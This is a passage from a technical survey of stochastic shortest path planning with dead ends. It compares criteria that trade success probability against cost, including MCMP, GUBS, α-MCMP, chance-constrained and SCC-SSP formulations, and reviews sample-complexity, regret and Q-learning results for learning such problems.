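As before, the better measure depends on whether the costs of failed attempts matter. MCMP avoids the fault that Teichteil-Königsbuch found in discounting because it stops counting at the dead end, so the costs of being stuck cannot influence the route.

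A very high finite penalty D makes the planner optimize for MCMP, not conditional cost. Above the threshold, the optimal policy has the lowest probability of failure and, among policies that tie on this, the lowest average cost over all runs, excluding the penalty. This is why no penalty could make the planner choose the ridge over the equally safe gully in the earlier example.

### Two linear programs

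MCMP can be written simply in terms of flow, the expected number of times that a run takes each action. When a dead end is unavoidable, no finite flow satisfies Guillot and Stauffer's balance equations, because flow that enters the dead end can never leave. The equations therefore have to become inequalities that allow the flow out of a state to be less than the flow in. The difference represents runs that stop in that state.

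The first linear program maximises the flow into the goal, and its optimal value is P*(s). The second minimises the total cost of the flow while keeping the flow into the goal at P*(s).

Neither program needs a list of dead ends. In the second program, flow can drain only at dead ends. If it drained at a state from which the goal was still reachable, sending it onwards would raise the flow into the goal above its maximum. If costs are positive, flow drains as soon as it reaches a dead end, because any further step would add to the total cost.

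In the valley, let t, b and w be the flows along the trail, into the boat and into the water. They add up to at most 1, and the flow into the goal is 0.6t + 0.6b + 0.5w. The maximum, 0.6, requires w = 0 and t + b = 1, so the first program may return any mixture of trail and boat. The second program minimises 7t + 8b under these conditions. Its solution is t = 1 and b = 0, which puts all the flow on the trail at a cost of 7.

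The second program can't minimise conditional cost directly, because the flow through an action includes runs that fail later. A planner has to reweight the probabilities first.

Trevizan and colleagues built on heuristic search algorithms that work with flows and explore only part of a problem, so they didn't have to solve the programs over all states. In their experiments, this made the planner up to ten times as fast as the best existing methods.

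### The price of a small gain in safety

Whichever cost breaks the ties, no saving can make up for even the slightest loss in the probability of success. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that the two-step rule can accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in that probability. In their example, one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at a conditional cost of 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.89 at a conditional cost of 1. The rule selects the first. Over 100 attempts, this brings one more success on average, while the total cost of the successful runs rises from 89 to 90,000.

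They also describe a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. Each stroke moves the swimmer forward with probability 0.8; otherwise, the swimmer drifts one place downstream. The person can walk upstream before swimming, or walk 10,000 metres to a completely safe bridge. If the river is four strokes wide, a swimmer who starts 20 places above the waterfall goes over it about once in 100 billion attempts, but the two-step rule still sends the person to the bridge.

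Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, extend the criticism to MCMP. In the valley, if the boat's chance of success rose from 0.6 to 0.600001, both criteria would select it even at a cost of a million. When probabilities come from measurements, exact ties may be rare outside the safe states, so cost may have almost no influence on the choice. The objection is much weaker in Frozen Lake, where the grid creates many exact ties.

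### When failure is beyond price

Kolobov and colleagues defend the rule for cases like their Everest example. If no saving could justify any additional risk of death, choosing the bridge is correct.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows what someone who puts success first and cost second has to believe. It starts from expected utility theory, which uses four axioms about preferences to derive a single number for the value of each outcome. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

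They then assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. This axiom, which they call Safety First, contradicts continuity. Suppose arriving in one hour is better than arriving in ten, and death is the infinitely bad outcome. Continuity requires some risk of death at which a gamble on the one-hour route is exactly as good as the safe ten-hour route. But under Safety First the gamble is better at zero risk and worse at any positive risk, so no such risk exists.

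If the other axioms hold and continuity holds among the safe outcomes, the person must compare gambles first by the probability of safety, then by the expected utility of the safe outcomes. No single number per outcome can represent this ranking. The result supports conditional cost over MCMP because the ranking treats all catastrophes as equally bad, whatever the person spent beforehand. MCMP fits a more general theorem, proved by Hausner in 1954, in which utilities are lists of numbers compared in order. A failed run that cost c would have the utility (−1, −c), and a successful one (0, −c).

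Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that cannot be traded off "may be less common in practice". They add that a single number may be enough when the problem is known and fixed. In a finite SSP, for example, a penalty above the threshold is enough.

Even the Everest example fits the two-step rule only partly. A climber who stays at base camp is safe but never reaches the summit. Under Safety First, if death is the catastrophe, staying is better than any ascent that risks death. In an iSSPUDE, only reaching the summit is a success, so staying at camp and dying on the way up both have a success probability of 0. The rule therefore selects an ascent even if it succeeds once in 100 attempts and kills the climber in the other 99. The rule is better suited to climbers trapped on the mountain, whose only chance of survival is to reach the goal, than to climbers who are free to go home.

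## How can success probability be traded against cost?

Many planners would accept a slightly higher chance of failure if it reduced cost enough, but the two-step rule never allows this trade-off. A finite penalty D allows it, but its effect on the success probability is hard to predict. Later criteria make the trade-off more explicit, either by scoring each run on both success and cost, or by limiting the probability of failure and minimising cost within that limit.

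### Scoring runs by utility

Freire and Delgado proposed GUBS, short for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics, to replace the two-step rule. A run with total cost C has the utility

U = u(C) + K if it reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not

The user supplies K, a bonus for success, and u, a function that falls as the cost C rises but stays between two fixed limits. The planner maximises expected utility, where a run's utility is u(C), plus K if the run succeeds. A common choice for u is e^(−λC) with a positive λ, which falls from 1 towards 0. If K is greater than the gap between the two limits, which is 1 for this choice of u, every successful run has a higher utility than every failed one, whatever their costs.

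The bounded function also handles infinite costs. When every step outside the goal has a positive cost, every failed run has utility 0, so failing early has no advantage over failing late.

The table applies GUBS to the river bank with λ = 0.1, including the detour that costs 20 and always succeeds.

| Crossing | Expected utility | K = 10 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.10 · (e^−0.1 + K) | 1.09 | 3.09 |
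| Careful | 0.99 · (e^−1 + K) | 10.26 | 30.06 |
| Detour | e^−2 + K | 10.14 | 30.14 |

The planner switches from the careful crossing to the detour when K passes about 22.9.

### Why the cost already spent matters

Suppose K is 10 and the hiker has already spent C before reaching the bank. This adds C to the total cost of every successful crossing, which multiplies its e-term by e^(−0.1C) but leaves the bonus K unchanged. As C grows, the remaining cost affects utility less, and the choice depends more on the probability of success. The careful crossing is better up to C = 8.3, and the detour is better after that.

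An ordinary policy gives one action per state, so it cannot express this switch. The planner needs a cost-dependent policy, which chooses an action based on the current state and the cost so far. Freire and colleagues prove that, under the exponential utility, the best policy becomes stationary beyond some finite cost. It then maximises the probability of success and uses the exponential utility only to break ties.

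Their exact algorithm computes this final policy first, then works backwards through lower costs. If costs are whole numbers, it considers every cost from 0 to the switching point in every state, which can take a lot of memory. They also tested approximate policies that change only at selected costs, which saved memory but lost a little utility.

### Alpha-strong priority

K also limits how much success the planner can give up. Suppose u ranges from 0 to 1, and compare a safer policy that succeeds with probability p with a riskier one that succeeds with probability q. The safer policy's expected utility is at least K · p, even if its costs are enormous. The riskier policy's is at most q · (1 + K), even if its successful runs cost nothing. The riskier policy can therefore win only if

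q/p > K/(1 + K)

With K = 1, a policy chosen over a safer one must have at least half of the safer policy's success probability, and with K = 9, at least 90 per cent of it. In Freire and Delgado's earlier example, where the success probabilities are 0.90 and 0.89, any K above 89 guarantees that the safer policy is chosen, regardless of the costs.

*GUBS criterion* (Crispino, Silva and Delgado, 2023) generalizes this kind of guarantee as α-strong priority. A criterion has this property if, in every SSP, it ranks one policy above another only when the first has at least α times the second's success probability. For the exponential utility, K = α/(1 − α) is enough to ensure this.

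*Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado, 2024) illustrates the property with a trip to the airport. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, leaving in two hours succeeds with probability 0.998, and staying at home never succeeds. The two-step rule has α = 1, so the traveller must leave now. A finite penalty and discounting guarantee only α = 0, which doesn't rule out staying at home. With α = 0.998, for which K is 499, GUBS may select either departure time but not staying at home.

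The guarantee is a worst case, and the chosen policy can be much safer. Freire and Delgado tested GUBS on a river 5 squares wide and 100 long, with a safe bridge at the far end. With K = 1 the guarantee was 0.5, but the policies succeeded with probability above 0.96 in all three settings of the current.

The choice of u also matters. In the strongest current, GUBS achieved a lower success probability than a penalty or discounting did for the same conditional cost. Freire and Delgado attribute this to risk aversion in u, and a smaller λ reduced the difference. However, the function they used is risk-seeking about cost, and Freire and colleagues classify it that way in their later paper. With λ = 0.1, a certain cost of 10 has utility 0.37, while an even chance of 0 or 20 has expected utility 0.57. So even if the user sets K carefully, u can still lead to a policy that takes unwanted gambles.

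*α-MCMP* (2023) achieves the same guarantee without a utility function. MCMP's second linear program keeps the flow into the goal at P\*(s), and α-MCMP lowers this requirement to α · P\*(s). The solution needs no record of past cost, although it may choose actions at random. But its success probability is always exactly α · P\*(s). If the only route costs 100 and always succeeds, setting α to 0.95 makes the planner give up immediately in 5 per cent of runs, because this lowers the average cost from 100 to 95. GUBS with any positive K would never give up in this case.

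### Limits on failure

A user may find it easier to name an acceptable probability of failure than a bonus for success. Hong and colleagues proposed the chance-constrained SSP in 2021, in which the user lists undesirable states and sets a limit Δ on the probability of entering any of them within H steps. As Roche and colleagues describe the method, the planner minimises expected cost over all runs and stops counting a run's cost once the run enters an undesirable state. The search quickly finds a cautious policy that respects the limit, then improves it while time remains.

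The limit restricts low-cost failures but does not remove the incentive for them. In the earlier example of a risky route that fails early, a planner with Δ = 0.6 and no penalty would still take that route, because its expected cost is 13 instead of 20. The horizon also matters, because this formulation does not require a run to reach the goal. With H = 5, a hiker who waits on the bank incurs a cost of 5 and never enters the rock, so waiting beats the careful crossing.

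Otsubo instead limits the probability of never reaching the goal to ε, and minimises either the conditional cost, as in S3P, or the MCMP cost. This is hard to solve directly because the failure probability is a long-run average while the cost is a total, so Otsubo replaces the failure probability with a discounted total. Each step outside the goal adds 1 − γ, discounted by γ per step. A run that never reaches the goal therefore totals 1, and a run that reaches it after N steps totals 1 − γ^N.

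This total is never lower than the true failure probability, so any policy that keeps the total below ε also keeps the failure probability below ε. This makes the policy somewhat more cautious than necessary, but the extra caution disappears as γ approaches 1. Otsubo then treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses how to weight cost against failure. The solution is a mixed policy, which picks one of several deterministic policies at random before the run starts and follows it throughout.

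Otsubo tested the method on a simulated robot that steers around two obstacles in a walled square, with random errors in its heading. The table shows the results of 100,000 runs per policy.

| Policy | Conditional cost | Collisions with obstacles | Collisions with the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3P, safest first | 19.34 | 9 | 0 |
| Conditional cost, ε = 0.05 | 16.10 | 2,735 | 279 |
| MCMP cost, ε = 0.05 | 16.11 | 2,764 | 250 |

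Allowing some failures cut the conditional cost by 17 per cent. The robot collided in about 3 per cent of runs, although 5 per cent was permitted. The approximation probably explains part of this gap, because with γ = 0.999 a successful 16-step run counts as about 1.6 per cent of a failure.

When Otsubo raised the cost per step after a wall collision from 1 to 100, the MCMP policy stopped hitting the wall, because this version of MCMP still includes the cost of one step after a collision. The conditional-cost policy hit the wall 264 times, because its objective excludes the costs of failed runs.

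### Minimising conditional cost above a safety threshold

Roche and colleagues call their problem the safety-constrained conditional-cost SSP (SCC-SSP). The user sets a minimum success probability, and the planner minimises the conditional cost among the policies that meet it. If the minimum is P\*(s), this is S3P. If there are no dead ends and the minimum is 1, it is an ordinary SSP. SCC-SSP is the same problem as Otsubo's conditional-cost version, with ε equal to 1 minus the minimum, although Roche and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no existing planner targets this objective. Their new contribution is an exact solution for whole-number costs and a fixed budget.

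The difficulty is that conditional cost is a ratio:

conditional cost = V/P

Let P be the probability of success and V the expected cost when failed runs count as 0, so that the conditional cost is V/P. The careful crossing has V = 9.9 and P = 0.99, and the hasty one has V = 0.1 and P = 0.1, so their conditional costs are 10 and 1. A hiker who tosses a fair coin to choose between them has V = 5 and P = 0.545, which gives a conditional cost of about 9.17. This is higher than 5.5, the average of the two conditional costs, because most of the successful runs are careful ones. Standard methods for constrained problems minimise costs for which a mixture's cost is the average of the costs of its parts, so they cannot minimise V/P directly.

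The ratio also makes the best action depend on past cost. Roche and colleagues show this with a state that has two actions:

- Retry costs 5 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1. Otherwise nothing changes.
- Gamble costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.6. Otherwise it leads to a dead end.

Suppose the user requires a success probability of 0.64. Gambling at once is cheap but reaches only 0.6. Retrying once and then gambling succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.6 = 0.64. The first attempt succeeds at a cost of 5, and the gamble succeeds at a total cost of 6, so

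conditional cost = (0.1 · 5 + 0.54 · 6)/0.64 = 5.84

A stationary policy cannot retry exactly once, because the state is the same before and after a failed retry. It can meet the requirement by retrying with probability 10/19 each time, but its conditional cost is then 6.125, because some runs retry many times. Choosing at random between the two pure policies before the start is worse still, with a conditional cost of about 8.66, because the planner would have to use the policy that always retries in a tenth of the runs.

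The cost so far is the only fact about the past that the planner needs. Two runs that are in the same state and have accumulated the same cost have the same possible futures and total costs. Roche and colleagues prove that a cost-dependent policy can therefore match any policy that uses the whole history.

Under GUBS with the exponential utility, a hiker who has already incurred a high cost becomes more cautious. SCC-SSP removes the incentive for low-cost failures, but it can create an incentive to abandon high-cost runs, because completing them raises the average cost of successful runs. Suppose a path costs 1 and leads with equal probability to a trail that costs 1 or a trail that costs 50, and both trails always reach the goal. If the hiker completes every run, this average is 26.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the planner can lower it to 2 by abandoning every run that comes to the long trail.

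### How the algorithm works

The method assumes that all costs are positive whole numbers and that the user sets a budget B. A run that exceeds B counts as a failure. The algorithm combines three ideas.

The program first includes the cost so far in each state, so that "at the bank, having spent 7" and "at the bank, having spent 8" become separate states. Since every step raises the cost, a run can never revisit an expanded state. The program can therefore compute all values in one backward pass, from the highest cost to the lowest.

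Dinkelbach's method, published in 1967, then replaces the ratio with a series of simpler problems. Each one is to minimise V − λP among the policies that meet the threshold, where λ is a guess at the conditional cost. If the minimum is 0, no permitted policy has a ratio below λ, so the guess is correct. If the minimum is negative, the minimising policy has a lower ratio, which becomes the next guess.

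The program enforces the threshold with a Lagrangian multiplier μ, which acts as an extra reward for success, and minimises V − (λ + μ)P without any constraint. In the backward pass, reaching the goal at total cost C counts as C − λ − μ, and failure counts as 0. Raising μ makes the policy more likely to succeed, so the program searches for the μ at which the policy just meets the threshold.

In the retry example with a budget of 100, the program starts at λ = 100. The best policy is then to retry five times and gamble, which has a ratio of about 19.5. With λ = 19.5, the best policy that meets the threshold is to retry once and gamble, with a ratio of 5.84. At λ = 5.84 the minimum is 0, so the program stops. In that last round, any μ between about 72.7 and 77.7 selects the right policy.

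If no single policy meets the threshold exactly, the program mixes the two policies whose success probabilities lie on either side of it. For a threshold of 0.66, it would retry once in 44 per cent of runs and twice in the other 56 per cent, choosing the number of retries at random before each run. Roche and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most two deterministic cost-dependent policies is always enough.

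### Benchmarks

Roche and colleagues compared S3P, the penalty method and SCC-SSP on nine versions of the triangular road network and seven river grids. They ran the penalty method with the same threshold as S3P and with penalties of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, keeping the best result. The table shows how much the penalty method and SCC-SSP reduced S3P's conditional cost over 20 thresholds, for six of the 16 problems.

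| Problem | States | States with cost added | S3P cost | Penalty method: average (highest) saving | SCC-SSP: average (highest) saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 22 rows | 1,014 | 71,400 | 62.8 | 1% (10%) | 17% (54%) |
| Roads, 40 rows | 3,282 | 409,000 | 120.4 | 1% (4%) | 10% (29%) |
| Roads, 25 rows, flat tyre risk 0.2 | 1,302 | 103,000 | 63.2 | 4% (22%) | 23% (60%) |
| Roads, 25 rows, flat tyre risk 0.5 | 1,302 | 103,000 | 91.0 | 0% (4%) | 10% (28%) |
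| River, 40 by 50 | 2,000 | 708,000 | 136.0 | 36% (37%) | 47% (60%) |
| River, 35 by 35, drift risk 0.4 | 1,225 | 335,000 | 101.0 | 0% (0%) | 23% (45%) |

SCC-SSP had a larger average saving than the penalty method on all 16 problems, and it solved each in under 5 seconds, while the penalty method took up to 51 seconds. In Roche and colleagues' results, SCC-SSP's lead in average saving falls from 19 to 10 percentage points as the risk of a flat tyre rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although they write that its advantage grows as flat tyres become more likely.

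The comparison favours SCC-SSP because it is the only one of the three methods that minimises conditional cost, as Roche and colleagues acknowledge. The highest savings also need careful interpretation. Lowering the threshold never raises the best conditional cost, so these savings come from the lowest thresholds. On a road network with extra spare tyres, S3P always reached the goal, at a cost of 47.1. With a threshold of 0.02, SCC-SSP reduced the conditional cost to 28.4, a saving of 40 per cent, but the car failed in 98 runs out of 100. This was still a much lower conditional cost than the penalty method's 39.8 at the same success rate.

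The number of expanded states grows in proportion to the budget. The largest river grid expands from 3,300 states to 1.5 million. Roche and colleagues suggest heuristic search to avoid listing them all, and leave costs that are not whole numbers to future work. A budget can also make a threshold impossible to meet. In the retry example, a planner without a budget limit can succeed with probability 1. With a budget of 100, the best policy is to retry 19 times and then gamble, which succeeds with probability 0.946, so no policy meets a threshold of 0.95.

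### What the user has to supply

| Criterion | Number to supply | If it is too lenient | If it is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite penalty | D, in units of cost | The planner gives up or takes cheap risks | Small gains in safety justify large costs |
| GUBS | K and the function u | The planner may lose much of the possible success | Cost has almost no influence |
| α-MCMP | α, a share of P\* | The planner gives up on purpose | The result approaches MCMP |
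| Chance-constrained SSP | Δ, the undesirable states and H | Cheap failures remain attractive | No policy may meet the limit |
| Otsubo's formulation | ε and γ | The planner accepts avoidable failures | No policy may meet the limit |
| SCC-SSP | Minimum success probability and B | The planner abandons expensive runs | No policy may meet the threshold |

A probability is easier to interpret than D or K, and a limit that is too strict at least produces a clear error. The other criteria always return a policy, so the user has to check its success probability separately. The user can set K from a probability with the α-strong bound. If P\* is 0.99 and the user needs a success probability of 0.9, α is 0.9/0.99 and K = 10 is enough. The goal-reward formula in the other 2026 paper by Roche and colleagues has the same purpose. On aircraft-routing and exploding-blocks problems, their method had much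 lower expected costs than a safest-first planner.

A limit that is too lenient gives no such warning. In the crossing example without the detour, an SCC-SSP threshold of 0.5 makes the planner choose the hasty crossing in 55 per cent of runs. The conditional cost falls only from 10 to about 9.01, while the success probability falls from 0.99 to 0.5. Few hikers would accept that exchange, but the planner places no value on success probability above the threshold. If λ is 0.1, GUBS would choose the careful crossing for any positive K, because it has the higher expected utility even without the bonus.

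Solving SCC-SSP for a range of thresholds, as Roche and colleagues did, would reveal the problem and show the user how much each further gain in safety raises the cost before they choose a threshold.

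## What changes when the probabilities must be learned?

All the methods so far use the exact transition probabilities. When a planner has to estimate them from experience, even small errors in the probabilities can produce an infinite error in its estimate of J*.

Suppose 1,000 hikers have hired the guide who charges 30, and all of them got across. The guided crossing costs 30 if the guide never fails, but its expected cost is infinite if the guide has any positive probability ε of stranding a hiker on the rock. The chance of seeing no failures in n crossings is (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 crossings, this is 37 per cent if ε is 1 in 1,000, and 99.9 per cent if ε is 1 in a million. More successful crossings can't rule out failure, because for any n, a small enough ε would probably produce no failures. After n crossings without a failure, the planner can be 95 per cent confident that ε is below about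 3/n, but J* could still be 30 or infinite.

Other measures of the crossing are much less sensitive to ε. When ε is between 0 and 0.003, the success probability is between 0.997 and 1, and the expected cost with a penalty of D = 1,000 is between 30 and 33.

The planner can also make the opposite mistake. If a boat stops at the rock with probability 1 in 1,000 per step, a hiker who watches for 1,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. If the hiker sees none, the estimated probability of a boat is 0, so the rock looks like a dead end with infinite cost, although its true expected cost is 1,000.

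A planner who knows a lower limit on every positive probability can avoid both mistakes. If no positive probability is below 0.01, the chance that a real risk never shows up in 1,000 crossings is at most about 4 in 100,000. But *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* points out that a learner cannot observe such a limit.

### Assuming a proper policy and a minimum cost

Learning theorists usually assume that a proper policy exists. J* is then finite everywhere, but the learner must still identify which policies are proper.

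In the simplest setting, the learner has a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) examines how many samples the learner needs in this setting. The paper was posted in 2026, but Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2022) had already cited it as a 2021 result in *Reaching Goals is Hard*.

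A minimum cost per step, c, limits the damage that estimation errors can do. Suppose a policy is proper in the learned model and costs at most V from any state. For each action, let η bound the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and true probabilities. At worst, the true probability of landing in the costliest state is η/2 higher than the learned one, and the probability of reaching the goal is η/2 lower, which adds ηV/2 to a backup. If ηV/2 is less than c, the policy is also proper in the true problem, by the same reduced-cost argument that supports Hansen and Abdoulahi's stopping test.

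Tarbouriech and colleagues base their analysis on a condition of this kind. If V is 100, η must be below 0.02 when c is 1 and below 0.0002 when c is 0.01.

Their main bound uses these quantities, with costs scaled so that no step costs more than 1:

- S and A are the numbers of states and actions.
- B* is the largest J* of any state, and is at least 1.
- τ is the largest error in cost that the learner may make from any state.
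- Γ is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to.

Ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the number of samples is

B*³ · Γ · S · A / (c · τ²)

Chen and colleagues removed the factor Γ and proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With B* = 10, S = 100, A = 4, c = 1 and τ = 0.1, the formula without Γ gives 40 million samples, and lowering c to 0.01 raises this to 4 billion.

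The bound contains B*/c, the longest an optimal policy could take on average. Tarbouriech and colleagues had left open whether this dependence on c was necessary. Chen and colleagues showed that it is, even when the best route is short, because the learner has to rule out slow routes with very low-cost steps. For example, an action that costs 0.001 and succeeds once in 10,000 tries has an expected cost of 10. Estimating that cost to within 1 per cent takes about 10,000 successes, or 100 million samples.

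### Planning with the most favourable model

The learner cannot rely on running value iteration on the estimated probabilities, because the estimated problem may have no proper policy. Tarbouriech and colleagues instead use extended value iteration, which at each backup picks the most favourable probabilities consistent with the samples.

If no boat has come after n steps on the rock, the chance of a boat at each step could still plausibly be as high as 3/n, so the rock's optimistic cost is about n/3, which is finite for every n. If the rock is a dead end, this cost grows with the number of samples, much as the rock's value grew with the number of sweeps in ordinary value iteration.

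The learner doesn't know B* either, so the algorithm starts with a guess of 1 and collects enough samples for that guess. If the highest optimistic cost over all states exceeds the guess, the algorithm doubles the guess and collects more samples. Because this test includes every state, a dead end would keep the doubling going forever, even if the hiker could take a safe detour. So the algorithm works only if some policy is proper from every state, not just from s.

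Searching through the plausible models at every backup takes extra computation. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* studied simpler formulas that approximate this search. Sweeps that use these formulas do not always preserve the order between value functions, and in one special case the values oscillated.

### When some steps are free

If steps can be free, no finite number of samples may be enough. Chen and colleagues prove this with a problem much like the bus shelter with free waiting, where a taxi costs 0.5. Suppose the learner samples waiting at most n times, and the traveller always stays in the shelter. The same observations could come from two other problems:

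- Each wait has a 1/n chance of leading to a place where reaching the goal costs 1. Taking the taxi is then better.
- Each wait has a 1/n chance of a free ride to the goal. Waiting is then better.

In both problems, choosing the wrong action costs 0.5 more than necessary. For n of at least 2, the learner sees nothing unusual with probability at least (1 − 1/n)^n, which is at least 1/4. A learner who sees nothing unusual must choose one of the two actions with probability at least 1/2. In the problem where that action is wrong, the learner therefore chooses wrongly with probability at least 1/8, whatever n is.

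A limit on the time to reach the goal removes this difficulty. If the learner knows that an optimal policy takes at most T steps on average, no free ride can have a chance below 1/T, and the learner can safely choose the taxi. Chen and colleagues prove that T then replaces B*/c in the number of samples whenever T is smaller than B*/c.

Tarbouriech and colleagues limit the time differently, by comparing the learned policy only with policies whose expected number of steps from each state is at most θ times the minimum possible. The largest of these minimums over all states, L, is called the SSP-diameter. The algorithm estimates L and raises every cost below ν = τ/(2θL) to ν. A policy in the comparison takes at most θL steps on average, so this change adds at most τ/2 to its expected cost.

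Bertsekas and Yu used the same added cost to handle zero-cost loops, but here its size depends on the required accuracy. Using ν as the minimum cost in the earlier bound makes the number of samples grow as 1/τ³, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples instead of four. Chen and colleagues restored the 1/τ² rate for policies with a fixed limit on their expected time.

### Learning without a simulator

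A learner without a generative model has to travel to a state before it can try an action there. Chen and colleagues show that finding a near-optimal policy can then take a number of samples exponential in the smaller of B* and S. This can happen even though a proper policy exists, because the learner doesn't yet know how to get back to the goal and start again.

They avoid this by letting the learner go directly to the goal from any state at a fixed cost F. This works like the give-up action with penalty D. With resets, their algorithm needs about

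B*³ · S · A / (c · τ²) + B* · F⁴ · S² · A² / (c³ · τ)

samples. For small τ, the first term dominates and matches the bound with a simulator. For larger τ, the reset cost matters a great deal, since doubling F multiplies the second term by 16.

### Regret and improper policies

We can also judge a learner by the cost it incurs while learning. Its regret over K trips from s is the total cost of the trips minus K · J*(s). If the regret grows more slowly than K, the average cost per trip approaches the optimum. In the crossing example without the guide, the regret is undefined as soon as a hiker lands on the rock, because that trip never ends, so its cost is infinite, and J*(s) is infinite too.

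*No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* gave the first algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than K in general SSPs. The algorithm, UC-SSP, interrupts a policy that takes too long to reach the goal and switches to one designed to reach it quickly. Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, compare its regret bound with later ones. The table omits constants and logarithms.

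| Algorithm | Main term | Additional term |
|---|---|---|
| UC-SSP | L · S · √(L · A · K / c) | L² · S² · A |
| Bernstein-SSP | B* · S · √(A · K) | S · A · √(B*³ / c) |
| EB-SSP | B* · √(S · A · K) | B* · S² · A |
| PSRL-SSP | B* · S · √(A · K) | S² · A · √(B*³ / c) |
| OPSRL-SSP | B* · √(S · A · K) | B* · S² · A |

No algorithm can improve on B* · √(S · A · K) in the worst case. EB-SSP had already achieved this bound, and Xu and colleagues match it with posterior sampling, which draws plausible models at random instead of working out the most favourable one. Their algorithm, OPSRL-SSP, draws several sets of next-state probabilities for each action and uses the one with the lowest expected cost. It also adds an imaginary state with a value of −2B*, so that actions with few samples look attractive.

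With S = 100 and A = 4, the main term exceeds the additional one only after S³ · A = 4 million trips. Before then, improving the main term may make little difference.

Xu and colleagues assume the two classical conditions and require an upper limit on J*, which the algorithm uses to set the imaginary state's value. Under these assumptions, the learner may still follow an improper policy and circle in a trap, repeating the same actions. But the algorithm chooses a new policy once the number of times it has taken some action has more than doubled since it chose the current policy, so it cannot follow the same policy round the trap for ever.

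Low regret doesn't give the learner a good policy to use afterwards. Tarbouriech and colleagues explain that a learner may change policies several times within a trip, and every one of those policies may be improper. In problems with a fixed number of steps, a learner can pick one of its past policies at random with a guarantee that it is probably good, but in an SSP, a policy picked this way may have infinite expected cost.

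This also explains why regret can be limited when steps are free, even when no number of samples is enough to choose a policy. A traveller in the shelter can wait for a while and then take the taxi if nothing happens, so the traveller never has to commit to waiting for ever.

### Bayesian learning and policy gradients

Ho and colleagues use Bayesian learning to estimate Q(x, a), the expected cost of taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. They start with a spread of beliefs about Q and narrow it as data arrive. They assume the same two classical conditions, stated for deterministic stationary policies.

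When costs are certain, the data impose exact Bellman equations, and beliefs that satisfy all of them correspond to proper policies. Sampling from such beliefs is difficult, so Ho and colleagues let the equations hold approximately. This brings improper policies back, as they show with a single state where the learner can stay or go to the goal, each at a cost of 1. The correct values are Q(stay) = 2 and Q(go) = 1. If a belief makes staying look at least as good as going, the equation for staying becomes

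Q(stay) = 1 + Q(stay)

Whatever the value of Q(stay), the two sides of this equation differ by exactly 1. With a tolerance of 2, an error of 1 hardly counts against a belief, and Q(stay) = −1,000 fits as well as −10. Ho and colleagues prove that the data give such beliefs infinite total weight, even after the learner has tried every action. Only the learner's initial beliefs keep that weight finite, and wide initial beliefs make the problem worse.

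Reducing the tolerance helps. At 0.01, an error of 1 is a hundred times the tolerance, so the improper policies lose almost all their weight. But with a smaller tolerance, the usual sampling method had difficulty finding the best policy in a small grid problem called Deep Sea. Discounting would make every policy proper, but it would also change the problem. The main experiments use deterministic actions, so one try is enough to learn where an action leads. They therefore don't test whether the method can handle rare failures.

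*Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration* (Nanda and Chen, 2026) makes the much stronger assumption that all stationary policies are proper, including those that choose actions at random. Natural policy gradient starts with every action equally likely, then gradually shifts probability towards actions with better values. Under this assumption, the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round, apart from a constant at the start.

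The proof relies on the contraction described earlier, which fails if any policy can cycle forever. The assumption therefore excludes the problem of the driver who could keep returning to node 1, although value iteration solves it. If improper policies exist but each has infinite cost from at least one state, Nanda and Chen still prove that a proper starting policy never gets worse, but they do not give a rate of convergence. Their algorithm also uses exact action values, so the result does not show how many samples a learner would need.

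### Learning the probability of success

Since a small hidden risk changes the success probability only slightly, a learner can try to estimate P* instead of J*. Quasar, the algorithm in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, does this without estimating the transition probabilities. It stores one number for each state and action, with the goal fixed at 1 and the dead ends at 0. After each step, it moves the number for the action taken part of the way towards the highest number at the next state. In the crossing example, if the Nth careful crossing moves its number 1/N of the way, that number is the share of careful crossings that succeeded.

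Q-learning, the standard method of this kind, usually relies on a discount factor to shrink errors. Quasar has no discount factor, so its convergence proof divides each state's error by the longest expected time until a run from that state ends, as in the earlier contraction argument for SSPs. Here a run also ends when it reaches a dead end. If T is the largest of these times over all states, an exact backup multiplies the largest scaled error by at most 1 − 1/T.

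If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, fails permanently with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing, T is 500 and the factor is 0.998. Quasar updates its estimates from one random next state at a time instead of an exact average. The resulting errors cancel out if it keeps trying every action and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate, and the estimates then converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1. From some point on, choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state is optimal, but the algorithm has no way to detect when it has reached that point.

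T is finite only if there are no traps apart from the goal and the known dead ends. In that case, every run ends either at the goal or at a known dead end.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* argues that this problem is different from an SSP. In the earlier example, where two actions succeed with probabilities 1/2 and 3/4 and otherwise lead to a dead end, an SSP with only the original goal cannot express the 3/4. A direct route and a long chain of states that both always reach the goal have the same success probability, but the direct route has a lower expected cost in an SSP with a cost for each step.

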